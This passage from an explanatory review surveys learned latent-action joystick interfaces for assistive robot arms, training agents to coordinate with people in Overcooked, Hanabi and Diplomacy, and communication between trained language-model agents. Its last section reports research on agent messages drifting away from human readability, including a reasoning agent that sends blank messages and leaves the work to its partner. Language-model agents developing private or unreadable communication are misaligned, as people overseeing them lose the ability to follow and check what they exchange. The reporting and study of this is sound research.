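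*Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the modes with a decoder. The joystick's position is a two-number code z, which the decoder combines with the arm's current state s to produce seven joint movements, a = φ(z, s). The decoder learns from demonstrations in which a person guides the arm by hand. The training objective has the same two terms as the gesture VAE's.

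This decoder limits how the machine responds, whereas the gesture decoder limited what a user agent could send. A person can push the joystick in any direction, and the arm will make movements similar to those in its demonstrations.

The researchers set out what a usable code space needs:

- *Controllability*: for any two arm states in the demonstrations, some sequence of codes moves the arm from one to the other.
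- *Consistency*: the same code has a similar effect in nearby states. If the joystick moves the arm right, the arm should not suddenly turn left a centimetre further on.
- *Scaling*: a larger push produces a larger movement.

In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) added *conditioning*, which makes the effect of a code depend on the situation. Pushing forward might move the robot's empty hand toward a cup, but tilt the cup once the hand is holding it. A code of two numbers can't describe every movement of seven joints, so its meaning has to change with the situation. That change must be gradual for the controls to stay consistent.

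In simulations, conditioning on the arm's state made the two joystick axes more distinct. In one task, where an arm had to move around and between circles, the two code numbers of a conditional VAE moved the hand in directions 74 degrees apart on average, where 90 would be ideal. Without information about the arm's state, the angle was 34 degrees, so both axes moved the hand in much the same direction.

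These properties still don't determine which way to push the joystick for a given movement. If we swap the two code numbers or reverse the sign of either, the decoder can be adjusted to match, and the training loss stays the same. The eight resulting versions are equally controllable, consistent and scalable. In the 2019 system, the researchers rotated the code space by hand so that, for example, moving the joystick up and down tilted a glass. The 2021 paper describes the mapping from joystick to code as "arbitrary" unless the robot learns it separately.

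### How people did with the learned code

| Task | Participants | Comparison | Result with the learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position a fork over one of three marshmallows | 10 | Standard control with automatic help, recorded from 24 other people | Right marshmallow in 44 of 50 trials; faster and with less joystick movement |
| Make a mock apple pie | 11 | Two joysticks that control the hand directly | Faster and rated easier, but no clear preference |
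| Cut tofu and prepare a marshmallow dessert | 10 | Direct control and the learned code, each with and without automatic help | Fastest when combined with automatic help |
| Similar eating tasks by remote control | 2 disabled men | Direct control similar to their own robot's | Dessert in under 2 minutes instead of over 5, with automatic help |

The marshmallow comparison is the weakest, because different people used the two kinds of control at different times. The statistical test also treated each trial as if it came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the apple pie study, the same people tried both methods. They finished much faster with the decoder, which had learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations. But they had a sheet that explained the joystick directions, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have guessed them.

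Participants in that study found the learned code easier but said they enjoyed the freedom of direct control. One accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and could not turn it upright again. The arm had entered a position absent from the demonstrations, where the decoder's output became erratic. The gesture decoder has a similar weakness with unfamiliar codes, but limiting the joystick's range would not have helped here because the codes were ordinary and it was the arm's state that was unfamiliar.

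The automatic help in the later studies estimates which object the person is heading for and adds its own movement:

final movement = (1 − α) × the decoder's movement + α × movement toward the likely goal.

The 2021 decoder also uses this estimate. At first the joystick chooses between objects, and once the robot is confident, the joystick controls finer movements such as cutting. This is a problem because what the joystick does now depends on an estimate that the person can't see. In simulation, users who changed their minds late could not reach the other object because no code led there any more. Losey and colleagues fixed this with a training term that rewards the decoder for keeping every goal within reach.

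The two disabled men, aged 28 and 42, had several years of experience with robot arms between them. They operated the arm from home over live video, and nobody adjusted the joystick directions to suit them. One said, "I wasn't sure right off the bat what the joystick directions meant", but found the control very intuitive after a minute or two. People can evidently learn a simple arbitrary mapping quickly if they see its effects immediately. The study had only two participants and provided automatic help in just one of its two conditions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the learned code.

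### Asking people which way they would push

A compact, smooth code can still move the arm left when the user expects it to go right. Li, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, therefore placed a small network between the joystick and the decoder, leaving the decoder unchanged. The network learns to compute the code z = f(h, s), where h is the person's push on the joystick and s is the arm's state.

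To train this network, the robot makes a movement and the person shows which push they would have used to produce it. If the mapping were linear and the same everywhere, two movements in different directions would be enough, because each push settles two of the four numbers in such a mapping. But people's expectations change with the situation, and nobody wants to answer hundreds of questions. Li and colleagues reduced the number by adding three assumptions as penalties in the training objective:

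- *Proportionality*: half the push should produce half the movement.
- *Reversibility*: the opposite push should undo a movement.
- *Consistency*: the same property as in the code space.

These properties can be checked on unlabelled movements. In simulations of the simpler tasks, the network learned from 10 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled movements. Training with any one of the properties made it about twice as accurate as training on the labels alone, and using all three brought its accuracy close to that of a network trained on 1,000 labelled movements.

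The person's answers determine which way to push, and these assumptions extend each answer to situations the robot did not ask about.

Li and colleagues then had ten people test the method on a real arm. They answered 7 questions before steering around an obstacle, 10 before pouring from a cup, and 30 before a task that combined reaching and pouring. Each person tried the full method, the unadjusted decoder, and a network trained only on their answers. With the full method, people finished sooner, moved the arm along shorter paths and spent less time undoing their own movements. They also clearly preferred it in a survey. With the network trained only on answers, some people got stuck because no push moved the arm in the direction they wanted. Asking each person 7 to 30 questions was thus enough to improve the mapping.

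Human demonstrations also help make a robot arm usable. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (Mehta, Parekh and Losey, 2021) tested a robot trained without them. The robot practised alone in simulation, where it was rewarded for changing the state of nearby objects in as many ways as possible. An autoencoder then compressed its movements into joystick codes. People completed tasks faster than with a standard control method, but the robot's unexpected behaviours confused them. Demonstrations don't determine which way a person should push the joystick, but they do limit the arm to movements that a person would recognise.

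### Learning the interface with the person

The method in *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) starts with a random interface. A person uses it for ten attempts at a task, the program computes a score, and a search algorithm proposes another interface to try. The method uses no simulated user, demonstrations or questions, and the program is never given the person's goal.

The score is the *mutual information* between the person's command x and the change it causes, from state s to state s′:

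I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

H(x), the *entropy* of the commands, measures how varied they are. The second term measures how much uncertainty about the command remains for someone who sees only the change. The score is high if the person uses many different commands and each has a recognisable effect.

For example, suppose a keyboard has four keys that a person presses equally often, so H(x) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each key types a different letter, the letter identifies the key with no uncertainty, and the score is 2 bits. If two of the keys type the same letter, that letter appears half the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty each time, so the score falls to 1.5 bits. If all four keys type the same letter, the score is 0.

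Shuffling the letters among the keys leaves the score at 2 bits. The formula measures whether commands have distinct effects and is indifferent to which command has which effect. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this for part of their objective and use a scrambled keyboard as their own example. They argue that the person will reveal the difference, because people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. Their full objective therefore adds two terms:

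[H(x) − H(x | s)] + [H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)].

The H(x | s) term in the first bracket cancels because it appears in the second bracket with the opposite sign, which leaves the original formula. The term was meant to penalise erratic commands, since it is large when a person does different things in the same situation. Without it, the scrambled keyboard still scores its full 2 bits when a confused person hits the four keys at random.

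The exact score therefore can't favour the familiar keyboard over a scrambled one by penalising confusion, but in practice the score might still favour the familiar one for other reasons. A confused user may drive a cursor into the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same effect. The program also has to estimate the score from a few attempts, using a network trained for only 1,000 steps, and regular behaviour may be easier for such a network to fit.

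### Half an hour with a rotated mouse

Reddy and colleagues first checked the score against records from earlier studies, which covered over 540,000 time steps of people typing by eye gaze, steering a simulated arm or playing a game. Higher scores tended to go with better performance. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

One set of records initially gave the opposite result. A program had helped people land a spacecraft in a game by ignoring commands that would have crashed it, so the commands had little effect on the next instant. The score became a better guide when the researchers measured the commands' effect at the end of the game instead. But they made that change after seeing the players' results. A designer with a new interface would not have such results, and would need to know in advance whether commands should have an immediate effect or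 a later one.

In the main human test, 12 people used a mouse to steer a cursor to a target. The interface rotated every movement by an angle, and the program searched for the angle that scored best. For comparison, people also made ten attempts at each of five random angles. Half of all possible rotations turn a movement by more than 90 degrees, so a random one usually sent the cursor off course at first.

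The search tended to end with a cursor that either followed the mouse or moved in exactly the opposite direction. Participants described both as fairly easy, and one said that with a 90-degree rotation "it was the hardest". A 90-degree rotation requires more thought at every turn than a reversed mouse, which a person can handle with a simple rule. The formula doesn't include this difference in difficulty, so it must have affected the score through what people did with each interface. Once participants could steer well, their paths to the target became nearly straight. Across people and interfaces, the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance.

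The search took less than 30 minutes and at most 300 attempts per person. However, the comparison with random angles somewhat favors the method. People had only ten attempts with each random angle before it changed, while the search proposed increasingly similar angles, so practice carried over from one to the next. Keeping one random angle fixed for half an hour would have shown how much people can learn without help from the interface.

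In the survey, people agreed more strongly that the adaptive system had improved over time (5.8 on a 7-point scale) than that the random interfaces had (3.3). Their sense of control rose from 4.1 to 4.9, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Reddy and colleagues also tried a task with no obvious mapping from the user's input to the controls. The first author played the spacecraft game with hand gestures, and a webcam measured the distances from the thumb to the four other fingertips. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to turn these four distances into two engine controls. After 200 attempts, touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, but the player learned to descend by alternating between the two gestures.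 The spacecraft usually avoided a crash and occasionally landed.

This is an arbitrary convention, much like the codes two agents invent. It is usable because the person was there while it formed and could adjust to it. But the experiment's only player had designed the method, and someone else might find the same gestures as puzzling as any other private code.

The same approach can teach a machine to signal to a person. In one of the examples from Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, a row of lights has to guide someone to a lost phone. The interface learns signals that maximise the mutual information between the phone's location, θ, and the person's actions, a:

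I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ).

A person who always walked away from the phone would give the lights as high a score as one who walked toward it, but people want to find the phone, so the interface doesn't need a description of the task. In tests with 37 people online and 11 in person, participants completed tasks more quickly and efficiently with the learned signals than with the alternatives. But the signals can look random at first, and the interface needs many interactions with each user to learn them. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) addresses this by adding assumptions about which mappings people find natural, much as Li and colleagues did for the joystick.

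### Robot control in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems for robot arms rely less on a learned code for the joystick. *LAMS* (2025) returns to ordinary control modes and uses a language model to switch between them automatically. It starts without task demonstrations and improves as users supply examples. *LAMS* argues that learned codes usually require many expert demonstrations, although seven minutes of them were enough for the apple pie task. Its concern about intuitive control is better supported, because the decoder had to be aligned by hand or by asking the user questions before the joystick matched people's expectations.

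*SAPS* (2026) combines a person's commands at every step with those of a pretrained *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The robot keeps responding to the person while the model plans ahead. A study with 14 able-bodied people compared direct control with three rules for sharing control, and a separate case study took the robot to a user's home. The skill comes from a large model trained without the user, so the joystick doesn't need a new code for each task.

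People also have to produce commands that such systems can interpret. *Adaptor* (2026) presents a system that learns from a few examples and works with different operators. The system had the highest success rate on all six tasks and required the least active steering, though that measure excludes the time the robot spent moving by itself. The competing methods did worse with novices because novices' movements differed from the expert recordings used in training. With experience, operators' movements came to resemble the experts', so an interface tested only on experienced operators could seem intuitive because they had already adapted to it.

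## Game partners: conventions in action and generative models of human play

Agents can settle on a private convention without sending any messages. If two cooks always walk clockwise around a narrow kitchen, each can count on the other to keep out of the way, though anticlockwise would work just as well. This kind of convention is part of the agents' ordinary behaviour, so designers have no separate signal to constrain.

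### Cooks trained with their own copies

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps.

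One of their agents learned by *self-play*, practising with a copy of itself. Another practised within a population of three agents. A third practised mainly with a human model, a network trained to imitate recorded games between people. The researchers had about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They trained this model on half of them and used the other half to train a second human model, which stood in for a new person in simulated tests.

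The self-play and population agents scored very well with each other. When paired with the second human model, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play in five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, which the researchers removed mostly because people watched or obstructed the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

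The self-play agents had rigid habits that caused problems when they played with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would travel in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and would wait there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with people than in simulation because people worked out these habits and adapted, which the human model could not do.

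In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well and relied on the model to earn points. Starting with self-play and gradually switching to the human model solved this problem.

### Other-play and the limits of shuffling

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) discouraged arbitrary conventions without human data. Their simplest example is a game in which you and a stranger each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if you choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. Agents that trained separately cannot agree on which of the nine to use, so they match about one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward.

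Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. *Other-play* maximises

E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. A convention that depends on particular labels stops paying, because the partner's labels keep changing.

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colour or rank and try to complete five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). During training, each agent sees the cards in its own random colouring. Suppose a hint of "blue" privately means "discard your first card". The partner sees that hint as blue only one time in five, so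 the private meaning is nearly useless. The hint's literal meaning still holds, because the cards change colour along with it.

| Training method | Score with the training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

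Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with the two agents, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two (p = 0.004). The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so good scores between separately trained agents don't guarantee good scores with people.

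Other-play can't remove a convention that stays the same after relabelling. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours doesn't change that rule. Ranks can't be swapped because a 1 must be played before a 2, so private meanings for rank hints can survive as well.

Other-play also cannot discover a human convention that depends on labels. In Lewis's signalling game, all the signals are interchangeable, so random relabelling would destroy every code, including the human one, and leave the receiver guessing. Hanabi suits other-play better because its rules give each hint a literal meaning that both players know.

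The designer also has to supply the relabellings. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that finding them is computationally hard in general, and instead train a series of agents at once, each learning to respond to the one below it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

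### A decoder that plays the partner

A single human model plays in only some of the ways people do. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, used a VAE to generate a whole range of partners for Overcooked. Their method, GAMMA, works as follows:

1. Collect recordings of two players cooking together. The players can be people or simulated agents, and each simulated dataset contained 100,000 games.
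2. Train an encoder to compress a player's behaviour into a code z of 16 numbers, and a decoder to predict that player's next action from the code and the game so far.
3. Before each practice game, draw a random code from the standard Gaussian. The decoder keeps this code for the whole game and plays the partner.
4. Train a new agent, the *cooperator*, by reinforcement learning to score well with these partners. Only the cooperator learns at this stage.

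Training balances the same two terms as for the gesture VAE, but the decoder learns to assign high probability to the player's actual next action instead of rebuilding a list of coordinates. A code represents something like a playing style or skill level, and a code between those of two recorded players should produce a partner with some of each player's habits.

Most codes learned from simulated agents may describe partners unlike any person. Liang and colleagues therefore encoded a few dozen human games, averaged the codes to get z̄, and drew new codes from a Gaussian centred on z̄ with the same spread as before. If the human games average 1.5 on one code number, about 93% of new partners will have a positive value there, compared with half under the original Gaussian. A small dataset can be enough because the program estimates only 16 averages. The researchers also used the human games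 to adjust the decoder.

### What happened with 80 players

Liang and colleagues compared three simulated populations. The simplest, FCP, consists of eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training so that their skill levels vary. MEP adds a reward for varied behaviour across the population. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains its agents to follow conventions that work badly with one another.

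Eighty people then played one-minute games with the cooperators. The second kitchen in the table has two soups, onion and tomato, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish.

| Practice partners came from | First kitchen, without the VAE | First kitchen, with the VAE | Second kitchen, without the VAE | Second kitchen, with the VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP agents | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi agents | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
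| MEP agents | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP agents, steered by human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The VAE raised the average in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The steered version did best in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that it led the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated from the scores in the table are 20% and 9%. In the second kitchen, the steered version's lead over the agent that practised with a plain imitation of people was not significant (p = 0.43).

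Some of the reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³. Values that small are very unlikely when each player plays only one game with each agent, so the analysis probably treated several measurements from the same person as independent. That would make all the differences look more certain than they are.

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the MEP row, where random codes produced a cooperator that scored 81 and 88 points with people, without any human data. Variety among the partners evidently made up for much of their unfamiliarity. But the CoMeDi agents never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the partners generated from them, which explains the poor scores in the second kitchen.

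Testing with a simulated human would have given a misleading ranking. When paired with a held-out human model, the steered version did not score much higher than the agent that had practised with a similar model. With real players in the first kitchen, it scored almost 38 points more than that agent.

### Why no private convention can form with this partner

In the touch-screen system, both agents kept learning and could still give natural gestures private meanings. In GAMMA, the decoder generates all of the partner's actions from a randomly chosen latent code. The partner doesn't learn from the reward, so it and the agent can't develop a new convention together.

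The frozen listeners in the picture game offered similar protection, but speakers learned to exploit their quirks. A cooperator that meets thousands of different partners gains little from exploiting a quirk that only one of them has. It could still exploit a weakness shared by all the partners the decoder generates. The partners' conventions also come from whoever made the recordings, and if those players were simulated, the conventions were already arbitrary.

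Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, went a step closer to the gesture system by training a policy to choose the codes. This policy, the *adversary*, looks for partners that the cooperator handles badly. Its reward is the *regret*,

regret = V(partner, copy of the partner) − V(partner, cooperator),

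where V is the expected score of a pair. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the cooperator, the regret is 60. A partner that can't cook at all scores nothing with either, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

Regret alone would still reward a saboteur that recognises its own copy by a "handshake" and deliberately plays badly with any other partner. To prevent this, Chaudhary and colleagues rely on the frozen decoder, which was trained only on agents that cooperate. The adversary also has no incentive to form a private convention with the cooperator, because its reward rises when the cooperator fails. In tests with people, the resulting agent, GOAT, outscored five earlier methods.

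### Learning both sides from demonstrations

*Co-GAIL* (Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2021) did train the simulated human and the robot together. It replaced the task reward with a discriminator trained to distinguish the pair's behaviour from recordings of two people doing the same job. The discriminator's input includes the situation and both partners' actions, so it can also detect when one partner responds to the other in a way that people would not. The gesture recordings did not show partners responding to each other.

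A code of two numbers represents the human's strategy, such as where to hand over an object. A *recognition network* estimates this code from recent behaviour. One training term requires it to recover the code that produced a simulated movement. Another requires the human policy to reproduce recorded actions from the estimated code, so that rare strategies don't disappear. After training, the simulated human is discarded, and the recognition network estimates a real person's strategy.

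Joint learning can overfit badly even with human demonstrations. In a simulated handover task, a comparison version without strategy codes succeeded 99.2% of the time with its own simulated human but only 23.7% of the time with replays of recorded people. Co-GAIL succeeded 81.2% of the time with its simulated human and 43.9% with the replays. The replays are a hard test because a recording can't react to the robot.

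Four people then tried each method 20 times per task, also in simulation. The table gives their average success rates.

| Method | Fetching treasure in a 2D game | Handing an object to a robot | Putting an object in a drawer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating one partner only | 62.5% | 28.8% | 10.0% |
| Joint learning without strategy codes | 52.5% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| Joint learning with codes, but not trained to reproduce recorded actions from them | 63.8% | 58.8% | 41.3% |
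| Co-GAIL | 88.8% | 72.5% | 61.3% |

Co-GAIL did best for every person on every task, with one exception. One person always handed over the object in the small area where a competing method had concentrated its training. With that person, the competing method succeeded 90% of the time and Co-GAIL 70%. The averages are rough because the study had four people, but the exception shows how a narrow convention can look excellent to a user who happens to share it.

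### Recognising a strategy during the game

GAMMA's cooperator uses one general policy for all its partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, which also learns a VAE from simulated play but then clusters the codes into partner types. The cooperator learns a response to each type and, during a game, has to work out which type it is playing with.

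At every step, the decoder predicts the partner's next action for each type c. When the partner acts, the program updates the weight w of each type in two stages:

w̃_c ∝ w_c × p(actual action | type c)^η

new w_c = (1 − α) × w̃_c + α/K.

K is the number of types, and η and α control how quickly the weights change. The first line gives more weight to types that predicted the action well. The second gives every type a small share of the weight, in case the partner changes strategy.

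Suppose there are five types, α is 0.05 and η is 1. No type's weight can then fall below 1%. If the partner switches to a type at that minimum, and that type gives each new action twice the probability the others do, it will have the largest weight after six actions. Without the minimum, the type's weight might have fallen to one in a million, and it would need about 20 actions.

In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or with an agent trained directly against the simulated population. People rated teamwork with TALENTS as more fluent and trusted it more than the directly trained agent. TALENTS learned without human recordings, but it can recognise only strategies similar to those in its training data. The directly trained agent did better in simulated tests set in a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone. The paper's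 suggested explanation is that so many of the generated partners were incompetent in this kitchen that TALENTS had too few successes to learn from.

People also change strategy in response to the agent, which none of these decoders model. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), a robot learns a code for the person's current strategy and a rule for how that code changes after each interaction. In one task, the robot earns a reward if it builds the same tower of blocks as the person. If it has learned that the person tends to copy its last choice, it can pick blocks that are easy to reach, because the person will probably pick them next. In tests with real people, the robot earned more reward than the comparison methods in this task and in a game of tag. As with the rotated mouse, the person is present while the convention forms, but here the robot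 also learns to influence the person's side of it.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) suggests that predicting a partner's intentions matters at least as much as practice with varied partners. In the study, 66 people played with three agents in a game where players can't see everything. They averaged 356 points with GAMMA, 370 with GOAT and 476 with a new agent that predicts its partner's intentions, and 48 of them liked the new agent best. The gap between GAMMA and GOAT was smaller than the standard error of either score, so GOAT's search for difficult partners brought no clear benefit here.

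*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes practice partners built from measured limits of human perception and movement. They behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and the planned test with people has not yet been run. Other new studies measure interference between partners as well as scores. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts blocked moves per delivery, and in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 players reported whether each agent got in their way. Such measures can reveal clashing conventions that people compensate for by doing more of the work themselves.

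### Diplomacy and the pull toward human play

Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give secret orders to all their units at once. In the version without messages, they communicate only through their moves. Their interests conflict, but a player can rarely win without help, such as support from another player's army in an attack.

DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly with others in the full game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but added a penalty for moves that people rarely make. Each player in the simulated games maximises

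expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ),

where π is the player's policy and τ is a fixed network that imitates human moves. After enough planning, this makes the probability of a move a roughly proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its expected score. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one has an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the agent picks the better move about 1.6 times as often as the other. With λ = 0.01, it picks it about 148 times as often.

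The resulting agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the players had a mixture of λ values, some of which keep them close to human habits. It then chooses its own moves with a very low λ, usually 0.0001. The penalty therefore mainly affects its predictions of other players' moves and leaves it fairly free to exploit good opportunities.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 14.3%. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games and are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength.

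| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human moves | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against a fixed imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard error was about 4 points for the top three agents, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The evidence for DORA's low rank is stronger. In a larger set of games among agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot. BRBot resembles an agent trained with a frozen partner, and Bakhtin and colleagues think it overfits to the mistakes of the network that imitates people.

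They also tried self-play without the penalty, starting from a network that already imitated people. The resulting agent scored 15% in games among the agents, and it got worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Diplodocus-High became much stronger with the same kind of training and still predicted human moves well.

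## Teams of language models, with and without readable messages

Language models start out much more like people than the Diplomacy agents did, because they learn from large amounts of human text before anyone trains them as a team, so their first messages are readable. But as in the signalling game, the task reward does not depend on whether the messages are in English, so they may not stay readable.

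There is little direct evidence on whether language models trained together develop messages that people can't read. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that over many interactions, both their messages and the concepts behind them may come to suit the agents instead of people. Its example of language drift is Lee, Cho and Kiela's translation experiment, which used small networks with weak English. In the closest modern test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a pair of models whose descriptions stayed readable, though a KL penalty helped keep them so.

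### A teammate that sends blanks

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a framework that trains two language-model agents together on reasoning problems. A meta-thinking agent guides the work and a reasoning agent carries it out. After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank messages at intermediate steps and left the work to the meta-thinking agent.

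The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and checking how much the later text changed. If it changed little, the step had little influence. In the trained pair, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the meta-thinking agent. This imbalance was not as large before training.

This is close to identity collapse, since one agent ends up with nearly the whole task. But a collapsed pair in the touch-screen task could still earn the maximum reward, whereas the blanks here led to wrong answers. Training had settled on a poor solution, as it did in some of Barrett's urn simulations. The study measured influence, not readability, so it doesn't show whether people could follow the messages the agents did send.

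### Paying for short and probable messages

In *Optima*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made readability part of the reward. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to play both agents in a team of two. In some tasks, each agent had some of the documents needed to answer a question. In others, one agent proposed a solution and the other criticised it.

The program samples several conversations for each problem and scores each one:

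R = task score − λ₁ × length + λ₂ × (1 / surprise).

Length is the conversation's token count divided by that of the longest conversation sampled for the same problem. Surprise reflects how improbable the text is under the original Llama model, so this term works much like the fluency term in the translation experiments. The model then trains on the best conversations, and the cycle repeats. The version in the table alternates between imitating the best conversations and learning from pairs of better and worse messages. It is compared with two Llama agents without this training, which debate in ordinary language.

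| Task | Untrained pair: score | Untrained pair: tokens | Optima: score | Optima: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about linked articles (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 25.9 | 544 | 74.2 | 55 |
| Similar questions (HotpotQA) | 28.4 | 571 | 55.6 | 63 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 71.4 | 478 | 77.1 | 88 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 72.5 | 515 | 80.4 | 247 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 29.8 | 1,518 | 29.3 | 488 |

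Training cut token use by between half and nine-tenths. Only the Optima agents had been trained on the tasks, so their higher scores may come partly from learning how to answer the questions rather than from better communication.

The messages came to look like database entries. In one example, the agents had to decide which of two films was newer, and each knew one release date. Each sent a small table with a title and a year, and they then agreed on the answer. This style came partly from earlier instructions. Chen and colleagues had first asked the model to write in various compact formats, such as lists, and then trained it on the best results with those instructions removed.

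Without the readability term, the first agent sent only "1968" and an answer that happened to be right, before it could have known the other film's date. On a science question about which event changes the Earth's surface most slowly, an agent trained without the term left out most of its reasoning, and its partner approved the wrong answer, a volcano. With the term, the partner objected to the volcano and the pair settled on wind.

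Readable messages seem to help the agents too. Chen and colleagues removed the readability term from three training methods and tested each on two tasks. The score fell in all six comparisons, by between 0.1 and 7.5 points, and the messages became shorter in five of them. Lee and colleagues had found a similar benefit when constraints on the English improved the German. The length term was mainly responsible for keeping conversations short. Without it, they were 2.7 to 6.3 times as long.

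No experiment tested the messages on human readers. A table of titles and dates is easy to understand, but the readability term measures only whether text is typical of the original model. It would not detect an ordinary sentence that had acquired a private meaning, as "Mike has a hat" did in the picture game. The same model also wrote and read every message, so the writer and reader would have picked up any new habit at the same time.

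### Small agents that learn from a language model's messages

Language models can also provide examples for agents that have no language of their own. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, describe a method called LangGround. They first had language models play team games through a text interface and recorded what the models wrote in each situation. Small networks then learned the same games by reinforcement learning, using messages made of 256 numbers. Training minimises

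task loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity between the message and the recorded sentence).

The recorded sentence comes from a language model that received the same observation and took the same action. A separate network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which the program compares with the message using cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence whose numbers are most similar to the message.

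This penalises relabelling. An agent that swapped its messages for two situations would move both away from the sentences that belong to them.

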